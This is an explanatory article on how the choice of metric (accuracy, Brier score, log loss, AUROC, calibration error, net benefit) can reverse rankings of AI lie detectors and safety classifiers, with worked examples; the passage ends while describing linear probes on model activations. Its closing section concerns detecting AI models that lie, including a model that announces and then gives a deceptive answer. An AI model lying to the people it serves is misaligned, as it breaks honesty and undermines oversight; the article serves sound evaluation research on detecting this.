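# How the choice of scoring rule changes conclusions in alignment evaluations

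## What do accuracy, Brier score, log loss and AUROC measure?

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend, or whether the tools for checking its behavior work. Researchers evaluate AI models themselves, detectors for lies in a model's answers, procedures by which people or weaker models supervise stronger ones, and reward models, which score responses to provide the training signal for another model. A test may produce thousands of results, which researchers usually reduce to a single number, or metric, to compare systems. The most common metrics are accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and AUROC.

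Two reasonable metrics can rank the same systems in opposite orders, so the choice of metric can determine whether researchers recommend or reject a detector. We call this a reversal. In forecasting research, a "scoring rule" is a formula that scores a single stated probability against the actual outcome, though people often use the term for any metric. Some of the most popular metrics are not scoring rules in the strict sense.

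### From a probability to a flag

Suppose a detector assesses an AI model's answer and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the answer is a lie. The detector may be a second language model that reads the text or a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity, but the scoring works the same way for both. People usually act on the number by setting a threshold, so that the detector flags every answer that scores above it and lets the rest pass.

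Lies are the positive cases here and honest answers the negative ones, which leaves four possible outcomes. A flag on a lie is a true positive (TP), and a flag on an honest answer is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A lie that passes is a false negative (FN). An honest answer that passes is a true negative (TN). Four metrics follow directly from the counts:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

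accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TPR + 1 − FPR)

The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of lies that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest answers that it flags. Each rate is calculated from only one kind of answer, so neither depends on the ratio of lies to honest answers. Accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector classifies correctly, depends on that ratio. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by giving the two kinds of answer equal weight.

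Accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank the same classifiers differently. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two classifiers that label AI responses as safety violations, using 1,000 responses of which 83 were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses. The second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second scored higher on accuracy, 90% to 85%, but lower on balanced accuracy, 75% to 81%. The first caught 16 more violations but raised 64 more false alarms, and accuracy gives a missed violation and a false alarm the same weight. A classifier that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either, and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

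Collot and colleagues conclude that balanced accuracy picks the right classifier. Their argument is sound for comparing how often different AI models misbehave, which is their purpose. The difference in misbehaviour rate that a classifier measures between two models equals the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, and balanced accuracy is TPR − FPR on another scale. A team that has to read every flagged response might reasonably prefer the other classifier.

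### Ranking without a threshold

Each threshold gives one TPR and one FPR. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the detector flags more lies and more honest answers, so both rates climb from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR (vertical) against the FPR (horizontal) over all thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. If a detector separates lies from honest answers perfectly, the curve runs up the left edge and then along the top, giving an AUROC of 1. If its scores carry no information, the curve stays near the diagonal and the AUROC is about 0.5.

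The area has a simpler meaning, which Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained for medical diagnosis: it is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a lie detector one can therefore skip the curve and count pairs, each made of one lie and one honest answer:

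AUROC = (pairs in which the lie scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of lies × number of honest answers)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives a short proof that a strictly increasing transformation preserves every pairwise comparison between scores, and therefore the sum of those comparisons, from which AUROC is calculated. The same transformation can raise or lower the Brier score, which depends on the distance between each score and the outcome. A transformation that merges different scores into ties can also change AUROC. AUROC therefore measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate lies from honest answers, regardless of what the scores mean as probabilities.

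### Scoring the probability itself

Accuracy discards most of what a probability expresses, since 0.51 and 0.99 raise the same flag. AUROC keeps the order and discards the size. The Brier score and log loss use the number as it stands. Write pᵢ for the probability that the detector states for answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is a lie and 0 if it is honest. Over n answers:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

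log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both. In the second formula, one of the two terms is zero for any one answer, which leaves minus the logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened.

The Brier score and log loss penalize confident errors differently. If a detector puts the probability that a statement is a lie at 0.1, and the statement is a lie, the penalty is 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under log loss. At 0.01 the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61, and at 0.001 they are 0.998 and 6.91. At 0 the Brier penalty reaches its maximum of 1, and log loss is infinite.

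The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to give forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason to state anything other than what they thought would happen. Statisticians now call a scoring rule with this property proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Brier's original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice those of the modern formula.

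One line of algebra shows that the Brier score qualifies. Let p be the true probability that an answer is a lie, and q the probability that the detector states. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the expected penalty is lowest only when the detector outputs the true probability. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an output of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.30 for 1. Log loss is also strictly proper, because the slope of its expected value, (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p.

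The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is not a proper score, because it rewards exaggeration. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while stating 1 gives only 0.30. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) notes that the error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is proper but not strictly proper. At a threshold of 0.5, any stated probability on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability scores equally well on average.

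AUROC compares lies with honest answers, so it needs at least one of each and can't be computed for a single answer. This means it is not a scoring rule in the strict sense. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, extended the idea of properness to scores for whole sets of predictions and found that AUROC can still be improper. The counterexample has four cases. Only the first two are positive with probability 1/2, only the third with probability 7/16, and only the fourth with probability 1/16. The third case is less likely to be positive than either of the first two (0.4375 against 0.5), but a forecaster who ranks it at the top has an expected AUROC of 33/48, against 31/48 for ranking by the true probabilities. This happens because when the third case is the only positive one, AUROC depends entirely on its rank.

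Byrne calls the example contrived, and it does need outcomes that depend on one another. If the outcomes are independent, or if the forecaster knows the number of positives beforehand, ranking by true probability is the best policy. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a forecaster who gets the order right receives the same score even if the stated probabilities are far from the true ones.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

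A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the answers to which it gives 0.8, about 80% are lies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, brought the subject to wide attention in machine learning by showing that large image classifiers were more accurate than the small networks of earlier decades but much too sure of themselves. They drew reliability diagrams, which plot the observed frequency against the stated probability, so that a calibrated system lies on the diagonal. For a single number they used expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it for a detector, sort the answers into M bins of equal width by stated probability, and with nₘ answers in bin m take

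ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |share of lies in bin m − mean stated probability in bin m|

Guo and colleagues apply the formula to a classifier's confidence in its own answer, replacing the share of lies with the share of correct answers.

ECE has serious faults as a way to rank systems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a model that always predicts the base rate, the share of positive cases, has an ECE of 0 although it cannot tell one case from another. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show a worse problem with finite test sets, where a forecaster who states the exact true probability of every case can expect a higher ECE than one who always predicts one half. The truthful forecaster's cases are spread over many bins with few cases in each, so chance creates a gap between the predicted and observed rates in each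 bin, whereas the constant forecaster's cases all fall in one bin, where chance averages out.

ECE depends on the number of bins, which the evaluator chooses. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differs by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, largely because the model repeatedly states a few round values such as 90, 95 and 100. In experiments with versions of one image classifier, Lu and colleagues found that the relation between ECE and predictive quality changes direction between 5 and 2,000 bins. They also found that squaring the gap within each bin fixes much of this problem, and makes the error truthful when they apply it to each class separately.

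It is tempting to use the Brier score as a measure of calibration instead. That is a mistake, though a common one: as Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, stress, the Brier score and log loss measure the overall quality of the probabilities, of which calibration is one part. The parts can be separated. Dimitriadis and colleagues write

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

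where uncertainty is the Brier score of always stating the base rate. For the other two terms, one replaces the detector's scores with the best-fitting probabilities that never fall as the original score rises. The drop in the Brier score that this refit brings is the miscalibration. The distance by which the refitted scores then beat the base rate is the discrimination.

### Three detectors, ten answers

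In a small example, an AI model gives ten answers, five of them lies and five honest, and three detectors score each answer.

- Detector A gives every lie 0.95 and every honest answer 0.60.
- Detector B gives four lies 0.99, the fifth lie 0.001, and every honest answer 0.01.
- Detector C gives four lies 0.7 and the fifth 0.4; it gives four honest answers 0.3 and the fifth 0.6.

The table adds a dummy detector that always outputs 0.5. The threshold is 0.5. Balanced accuracy equals accuracy because the two kinds of answer are equally common.

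| Detector | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.181 | 0.484 | **1.00** |
| B | 80% | 0% | **90%** | **0.100** | 0.700 | 0.80 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.144 | **0.469** | 0.96 |
| Always 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

Accuracy ranks B first, C second and A last, and AUROC reverses that order. The Brier score gives the same order as accuracy, and only log loss ranks C first. The disagreement between accuracy and AUROC matters most in practice because researchers mostly report those two metrics. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. For binary classifiers, accuracy was the most common metric at the two conferences outside health care, followed by AUROC, and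 AUROC was the most common at the health-care conference. The Brier score appeared in under 15% of papers and log loss in under 5%.

Detector A's scores are all too high. It scores every lie above every honest answer, so it ranks all 25 pairs correctly and its AUROC is perfect. But the honest answers score 0.60, which is above the threshold, so it flags everything. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases its accuracy from 50% to 100%. The Brier score and log loss do not use a threshold, but they also penalize the high scores on honest answers. Each honest answer adds 0.36 to the Brier total and 0.916 to the log-loss total, while each lie adds almost nothing to either. The averages over the ten answers are a Brier score of 0.181 and a log loss of 0.484.

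Detector B is almost exactly right on nine answers and almost completely wrong on the tenth, a lie it misses. Its accuracy is 90%. Under the Brier score, the missed lie adds 0.998, nearly all of B's total, but no single answer can add more than 1, and B still has the lowest average. Under log loss, the same lie accounts for 6.908 of a total of 6.998, so B's average is 0.700, worse than the 0.693 that the dummy gets by answering 0.5 every time. B's AUROC falls to 0.80 because the missed lie scores below all five honest answers, which puts five of the 25 pairs in the wrong order.

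B's log loss and AUROC depend heavily on a difference that few people reading a detector's output would care about. If B had given that lie 0.01 instead of 0.001, its accuracy would be the same and its Brier score would fall only from 0.100 to 0.098. But its log loss would drop to 0.470, slightly worse than C's, and its AUROC would rise to 0.90 because the lie would tie with the honest answers.

Detector C's scores all stay close to 0.5. It makes two errors at the threshold, one more than B, but each error has a log loss of only 0.916. Its eight correct answers have a log loss of 0.357 each, compared with 0.010 for each of B's nine. C's AUROC is 0.96 because it misranks one pair, scoring a lie at 0.4 and an honest answer at 0.6. C's log loss is only 0.015 lower than A's, which is not a statistically meaningful difference on ten answers.

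The components of the Brier score show why it agrees with accuracy here. Uncertainty is 0.250 for all three. Discrimination is 0.250 for A, 0.200 for C and 0.167 for B, the same order as AUROC. Miscalibration is 0.181 for A, 0.094 for C and 0.017 for B, and these differences are larger than those in discrimination, so they determine the result. All of A's Brier score is miscalibration, which a refit on enough answers with known labels would remove. Most of B's would remain, because no refit that keeps B's ordering of the answers can separate the missed lie from the honest answers.

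ECE does not settle the ranking. With ten bins, it is 0.099 for B, 0.325 for A and 0.360 for C. With two bins, B stays at 0.099, C drops to 0.120, and A becomes the worst at 0.275. C's ECE drops because the wider bins group its mistaken scores with its correct ones, so the gaps partly cancel. The dummy has an ECE of 0 in both cases.

Such reversals also occur in real data. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a better mean Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log loss against Dublin's 0.587. Log loss becomes infinite if even one forecast made with complete certainty turns out wrong. The Dublin forecast was better at telling flare days from quiet ones but worse calibrated, much like C compared with B.

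During training, a network can improve on one metric while getting worse on another. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on those images rose. Choosing the final version by accuracy would have meant keeping a later one than choosing by log loss.

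## What decision does each metric assume?

A detector's probabilities matter because people act on them. Flagging an honest answer wastes a reviewer's time or blocks a useful reply, while missing a lie can do harm, and the two errors are rarely equally bad. Accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and AUROC each build in a different assumption about how bad each error is, or about how the user will set the threshold, which is why they lead to different conclusions about detectors A, B and C.

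### The cost-based threshold

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If an answer has probability p of being a lie, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, since the flag is a mistake only if the answer is honest. Passing it costs p × C_FN on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

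The right-hand side is the cost-based threshold, t, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the costs are equal, t is 0.5, and if a miss costs as much as 19 false alarms, t is 0.05.

In practice, correct decisions also have costs, since someone has to read a flagged answer even when it is a lie. The formula still holds if each cost is the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one. Flores and colleagues use a model from Ångström's 1922 work on weather warnings, in which every warning costs C and every missed event costs L. A false alarm costs C more than correctly giving no warning, and a miss costs L − C more than a correct warning, so the threshold is C/L. If reading a flagged answer takes 5 minutes and repairing the damage from an unnoticed lie takes 100 minutes, a reviewer should read every answer whose probability of being a lie is above 0.05.

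The table applies the rule to the ten answers from the earlier example. The cheaper error counts as one unit of cost.

| Relative cost | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 19 false alarms | 0.05 | **5** | 19 | **5** |
| A miss costs 2 false alarms | 0.33 | 5 | 2 | **1** |
| Equal costs | 0.50 | 5 | **1** | 2 |
| A false alarm costs 2 misses | 0.67 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.05, A and C flag everything and raise five false alarms each, while B misses the lie it scored at 0.001. At 0.33, C makes one error, a false alarm. At 0.5, B does best, with one miss. At 0.67, A makes no errors, because the threshold falls between its scores for honest answers and its scores for lies.

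Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is the right metric if both kinds of error are equally bad. Balanced accuracy gives more weight to errors on the rarer class. In the comparison of safety classifiers by Collot and colleagues, harmless responses outnumbered violations by 917 to 83, so balanced accuracy counts a missed violation as much as about 11 false alarms, while accuracy counts it as much as one. The more sensitive classifier raised four extra false alarms for each extra violation it caught, so it scored better on balanced accuracy and worse on accuracy. Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that both weightings are almost certainly wrong for a real problem, because researchers adopt them for convenience without studying the consequences of the errors.

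The rule also assumes that the detector's score can be used as the true probability. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that this has to hold only around the threshold in use, t. An answer's true probability must be on the same side of t as its score. Detector A fails this condition at a threshold of 0.5, because it gives honest answers a score of 0.60, but meets it at every threshold between 0.60 and 0.95.

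### Proper scoring rules as averages over thresholds

Developers often choose a detector before they know how much loss its errors will cause, and that loss may differ between users. They can therefore average the loss over many thresholds. To put all thresholds on one scale, let the losses from the two kinds of error sum to 1, so that a false alarm has a loss of t and a miss has a loss of 1 − t. The threshold based on these losses is still t.

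Suppose that the detector states a probability q for some answer. If the answer is honest, the detector raises a false alarm at every threshold below q. If it is a lie, the detector misses it at every threshold from q upward. With a weight w(t) on each threshold, the total loss is

honest answer: ∫₀^q t × w(t) dt

lie: ∫_q^1 (1 − t) × w(t) dt

With a weight of 2 at every threshold, the first integral is q² and the second is (1 − q)², which is the Brier score. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the factor t cancels in the first integral and 1 − t cancels in the second:

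honest answer: ∫₀^q 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − q)

lie: ∫_q^1 1/t dt = −ln q

Log loss is a weighted average of the losses from decisions made at different probability thresholds. So is every other proper scoring rule, apart from some technical exceptions, a result that Dimitriadis and colleagues credit to Schervish (1989). A rule is strictly proper if almost every threshold has a positive weight. Accuracy is not strictly proper because it puts all its weight on the 0.5 threshold.

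Log loss is so sensitive to extreme probabilities because it gives extreme thresholds so much weight. Its weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 21 at 0.05, 101 at 0.01 and 1,001 at 0.001. Log loss spreads its weight evenly on a logarithmic scale of how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. The range from 1 to 10 times as bad therefore gets as much weight as the range from 100 to 1,000 times as bad. The Brier score gives that higher range less than 1% of its weight.

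For example, detector B's missed lie, scored at 0.001, has a log loss of 6.91. Thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01, between 0.01 and 0.1, and between 0.1 and 1 each contribute 2.30. The lowest range, which applies when a miss is roughly 100 to 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, supplies a third of the log loss but less than 2% of the lie's Brier penalty. Raising the score to 0.01 therefore improves B's log loss a lot but barely affects its Brier score.

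It also explains why B does better on the Brier score and C on log loss. B does worse than C at almost every threshold below 1/6, where B's one miss is worse than C's five false alarms. Those thresholds account for 30% of B's Brier score but 74% of its log loss.

### Brier score or log loss?

One argument for log loss is that it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what happened. This matters only with three or more possible outcomes, because with two, the probability of a lie also fixes the probability of an honest answer. Suppose a classifier sorts answers into correct, mistaken and deceptive, and gives 0.6 to "deceptive" when the answer is deceptive. Its log loss is 0.51 no matter how it divides the other 0.4. Its Brier score, summed over the three categories, is 0.32 if one wrong category gets all of the 0.4 and 0.24 if the two wrong categories share it equally.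 Apart from changes of scale, log loss is the only strictly proper rule that is local with three or more outcomes. Locality may not be an advantage if a team cares which wrong category the classifier favored.

The stronger argument for log loss comes from information theory. If the answers are independent, a detector's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole set of labels. Across the ten answers the total is 7.00 for B and 4.69 for C, so C gave the actual labels about ten times the probability that B did. Someone who thought one of the two detectors was stating true probabilities, and initially considered each equally likely to be that one, should now favor C by about ten to one. The difference in total log loss measures how strongly the data support one set of probabilities over another, which a difference in Brier scores does not.

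The main argument for the Brier score is that no single answer can add more than 1 to the total, which limits the damage from wrong labels. Suppose every answer in a batch is honest, but annotators label 1% of them as lies. A detector that gives each answer a one-in-a-million probability of being a lie has a mean log loss of 0.138 on these labels, while one that gives each answer a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 0.056. The annotators' mistakes make the better detector's loss more than twice as high as the other's. The detector that matches the faulty labels also gets a better Brier score, but only slightly (0.0099 versus 0.0100). This is a practical concern because labels for deception often depend on judging what a model knew or intended.

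The economist Reinhard Selten objected to log loss. In a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, he called it an unacceptable value judgment to take small differences between small probabilities so seriously, and to treat a mistaken zero as unforgivable. For example, among 17 forecasts of strong solar flares covering 431 days, the one from NICT, a Japanese research institute, gave only probabilities of 0 or 1. It had by far the best Brier score and the lowest loss at most thresholds, but its log loss was infinite.

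Selten's objection is weaker if a miss could be catastrophic. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for investigating is 0.0001, so a forecast of 0.001 warrants investigation and one of 0.00001 does not. The Brier score gives only 0.1% of its weight to thresholds below 0.001. But log loss is a poor remedy, because it gives equal weight to thresholds above 0.999, which are appropriate only when a false alarm is far worse than a miss. A team that knows which error is worse should use a metric that reflects that.

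### AUROC and flagging a fixed share

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it suits decisions in which the user flags a fixed share of the answers, starting with the highest scores. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) shows that if every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected loss is a linear function of AUROC.

Choosing at random what share of answers to flag is equivalent to picking one answer at random and flagging everything that scores above it. The error rate is then the probability that the detector misclassifies a second answer picked at random. We write π for the base rate.

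- With probability π² both answers are lies, and the detector misses the second half the time.
- With probability (1 − π)² both are honest, and it flags the second half the time.
- With probability 2π(1 − π) there is one of each, and it errs if the honest answer outscores the lie, which has probability 1 − AUROC.

The average error rate is therefore

π²/2 + (1 − π)²/2 + 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

If half the answers are lies, the error rate ranges from 1/4 for a perfect ranking to 3/4 for a completely reversed one. Even a perfect ranking leads to errors because the randomly chosen share is usually too large or too small.

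A more sensible user would flag more answers when misses are worse relative to false alarms. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also consider a user who sets the flagged share equal to C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), and so flags 95% of answers if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The expected loss over all cost ratios is again linear in AUROC, and always lower than with a random share. If a classifier spaces its scores evenly between 0 and 1, flagging by share and flagging by probability are the same policy, and Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Technical Note*, show that this loss then equals the Brier score.

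For other classifiers, the better model can depend on which of the two policies is used. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a naive Bayes model (AUROC 0.79, Brier score 0.33) with a decision tree (AUROC 0.67, Brier score 0.24). They calculate each model's expected loss, treating all cost ratios as equally likely.

| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
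| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | **0.375** |
| At the cost-based threshold | 0.328 | **0.231** |
| By flagging a share that depends on the costs | **0.188** | 0.248 |

A model's expected loss depends on how the user turns its scores into actions. The naive Bayes model ranks cases well, but its probabilities are poor. It has the lowest expected loss in the table if the user relies only on the ranking, but not if the user takes the probabilities at face value.

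### Hand's objection and the reply

Hand argued in 2009 that AUROC is an incoherent measure of classification performance. His argument assumes a user who knows how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm and picks the best threshold for that ratio. Each ratio then has a minimum loss, and the user can average these losses over the ratios that seem plausible. Hand showed that AUROC is such an average, but that its weights come from the distribution of the classifier's own scores. AUROC therefore applies different assumptions about how bad a miss is to classifiers with different score distributions, although the harm from a miss does not depend on which classifier made it. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimeters, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

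Detectors B and C show the effect. Hand's derivation needs calibrated scores, so we first refit each detector's scores, as in the decomposition of the Brier score. B then gives 1/6 to each of six answers, one of which is a lie, and correctly gives the other four 0 or 1. C gives 1/2 to each of two answers, one of which is a lie, and correctly gives the other eight 0 or 1. In Hand's formula, AUROC evaluates B's errors at a threshold of 1/6, where one miss counts as much as five false alarms, and C's at 1/2, where the two errors count equally. The refitted detectors have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.98, but these values are calculated with different relative weights for misses and false alarms.

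As a replacement, Hand proposed the H measure, which applies one set of weights to every classifier. The default weight is 6t(1 − t), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at both extremes, the opposite of log loss. Hand admits that this default is arbitrary and recommends other weights for anyone who knows which error is worse.

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) replies to Hand. It accepts his algebra but rejects the assumption that users always find the best threshold. Many users never look at an ROC curve, and a threshold that is best on one data set may not be best on the next. If the user instead takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, AUROC is linear in the expected loss and all cost ratios are equally likely for every classifier, which removes the incoherence. The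 paper adds that the H measure is a variant of the area under the cost curve, an existing metric, and that its weights are no better justified than uniform ones.

The reply shows that AUROC has a coherent meaning, but few people would choose a threshold at random without regard to costs. The version in which the user flags a fixed share is more realistic, and Hand's side allows for it. Hand noted in 2009 that if a screening program is equally likely to accept any share of the population, the average share of cases it catches is a linear function of AUROC. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) limits the charge of incoherence to decisions that depend only on a case's own score and the threshold, not on other cases' scores. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which kind of decision is typical. AUROC has a sound interpretation for a team that can read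 only a certain number of transcripts a day, but a much weaker one for a filter that judges each answer separately.

### Net benefit, bounded scores and a guide to metrics

Flores and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) turn this distinction into a guide. They ask whether the decisions are independent or compete for a fixed number of flags, K, and whether the evaluator knows the threshold or K when choosing the model.

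| | Independent decisions | Only the top K cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K known | Net benefit; accuracy if costs are equal | Precision or recall among the top K |
| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive. If every detector flags K cases from the same set, which contains P positives, the loss on the scale used above is tK + (1 − t)P − TP, where TP is the number of true positives. Only TP varies between detectors, so precision, recall and loss all rank the detectors the same way.

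Net benefit comes from medicine, where Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 to judge whether acting on a prediction does patients more good than harm. For n cases,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss, so the formula weights false alarms by their relative harm before subtracting them from true positives. At a threshold of 0.05, B has a net benefit of 0.40, equivalent to catching 40 lies in every 100 answers without a false alarm. A and C each have 0.50 − 0.50/19, or about 0.47. At any one threshold, a higher net benefit means less total harm from errors. Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, so a detector with a negative value is worse than flagging nothing.

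Accuracy is equivalent to net benefit only when the two kinds of error are equally harmful, yet in the conference survey by Flores and colleagues, more than half of the relevant papers outside health care reported it. They conclude that researchers mostly use metrics that do not fit the decisions they study. The count is fairly solid, since a second language model confirmed the pattern and people checked a handful of papers. The claim of a mismatch has weaker support. The second model's output suggested that the decisions were overwhelmingly independent, but Flores and colleagues left that result out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning.

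They propose a bounded-threshold score for the common situation in which a team can't name one threshold but can rule out most of them. It averages the loss only over thresholds between two limits, a and b. To compute the bounded Brier score, they replace every stated probability below a with a and every one above b with b, then take the Brier score. They do the same with the true labels in place of the stated probabilities, subtract this second score from the first, and divide by b − a. The bounded version of log loss follows the same steps but divides by the difference between the log-odds of b and a.

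For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20, the bounded Brier score is 0.125 for A and C and 0.175 for B. This makes B the worst of the three, although it was the best on the ordinary Brier score. B's advantage there comes from higher thresholds, which do not matter to a team that considers a miss 4 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

The bounded Brier score also addresses a criticism that Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers made of the Brier score in 2017. Flores and colleagues repeated the 2017 simulation, which compares several tests for a disease that affects 20% of patients. A highly sensitive test had a Brier score of 0.41, about twice as bad as the 0.20 for declaring everyone healthy. But at a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test had the highest net benefit, 0.17, while declaring everyone healthy had a net benefit of zero. Averaged over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the bounded Brier score was best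 for the sensitive test, at 0.12, and worst for declaring everyone healthy, at 0.35.

A similar reversal occurred with real patients. Doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they offer her the preventive drug tamoxifen, and proposed thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary log loss, at 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the others. But it had the best bounded log loss for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, at 0.0123 against 0.0153.

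Bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper, because they can't distinguish between two probabilities that are both above or both below the range. With an upper limit of 0.20, a detector gets the same score for stating 0.3 as for stating 0.99. An evaluator could also choose the limits after seeing which detector benefits from them, so it is best to fix them beforehand.

### When no reversal is possible

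Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the loss at each threshold, so a detector with a lower loss at every threshold scores better under every proper rule. It also has the higher net benefit at every threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting the loss against the threshold, a graph known as a Murphy curve, and checking whether one detector's curve lies below the other's throughout. If the curves cross, each detector scores better under some proper rule, because a rule can put most of its weight on the thresholds where that detector has the lower loss.

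The curves of A, B and C cross several times. C has the lowest loss at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.4, B between 0.4 and 0.6, and A between 0.6 and 0.95. In the solar-flare data, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecast had a lower loss than the Korean one at every threshold, so no choice of proper rule could change their order. The curves of the Korean and Dublin forecasts do cross, and the Brier score and log loss rank these two forecasts in opposite orders. Dublin's has the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean one does above 0.50.

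A detector can have a higher ROC curve than another and still incur a higher loss. Detector A has a perfect ROC curve, above those of B and C, yet at a threshold of 0.5 its loss is five times B's. The ROC curve shows what a detector could achieve with a well-chosen threshold, while the Murphy curve shows the loss if users take the detector's probabilities at face value. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the two kinds of curve cross equally often if both detectors are calibrated. In that case, a detector whose ROC curve is higher throughout also has the lower loss at every threshold.

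The guarantee also fails in the other direction, because a detector can have the same or lower loss at every threshold and still have a lower AUROC. Suppose a detector gives one honest answer 0.999, all five lies 0.998 and the other four honest answers 0.997. Its AUROC is 0.80. The dummy that always outputs 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.50, but its loss is never higher than the detector's, and it is lower at every threshold between 0.5 and 0.999.

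If two detectors each output the true probability given their evidence, and one has all the evidence the other has and more, the better-informed detector never has a higher expected loss at any threshold. Competing detectors usually rely on different evidence and have different flaws, so their loss curves tend to cross. Hand cites a 1998 study in which Provost and colleagues compared several classifiers on ten data sets. A single classifier had the highest ROC curve throughout on only one of the ten.

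## Does a high AUROC mean that a detector catches lies?

Lie detectors for AI models may use a model's internal activity as it answers, the transcript, or the model's answers to further questions. Researchers often compare these detectors by AUROC, which is a good measure of whether a detector has picked up any signal of lying. But a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most lies if the user allows few false alarms.

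### How lie detectors work

Most lie-detection research counts a statement as a lie if the model asserts something that it believes to be false. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers typically ask the same question several times without any pressure to lie and treat a consistent answer as the belief. The definition of a lie does not require an intention to mislead. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, points out that it therefore covers a model that says it will give a deceptive answer and then gives one, which most people would not call lying.

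A linear probe uses a model's activations, the numbers by which the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers. Llama 3.3 70B, a model that appears in many of these tests, has 80 layers with 8,192 numbers per token in each. The probe takes one layer, usually averages the numbers over the tokens of the answer, and computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂h₈₁₉₂

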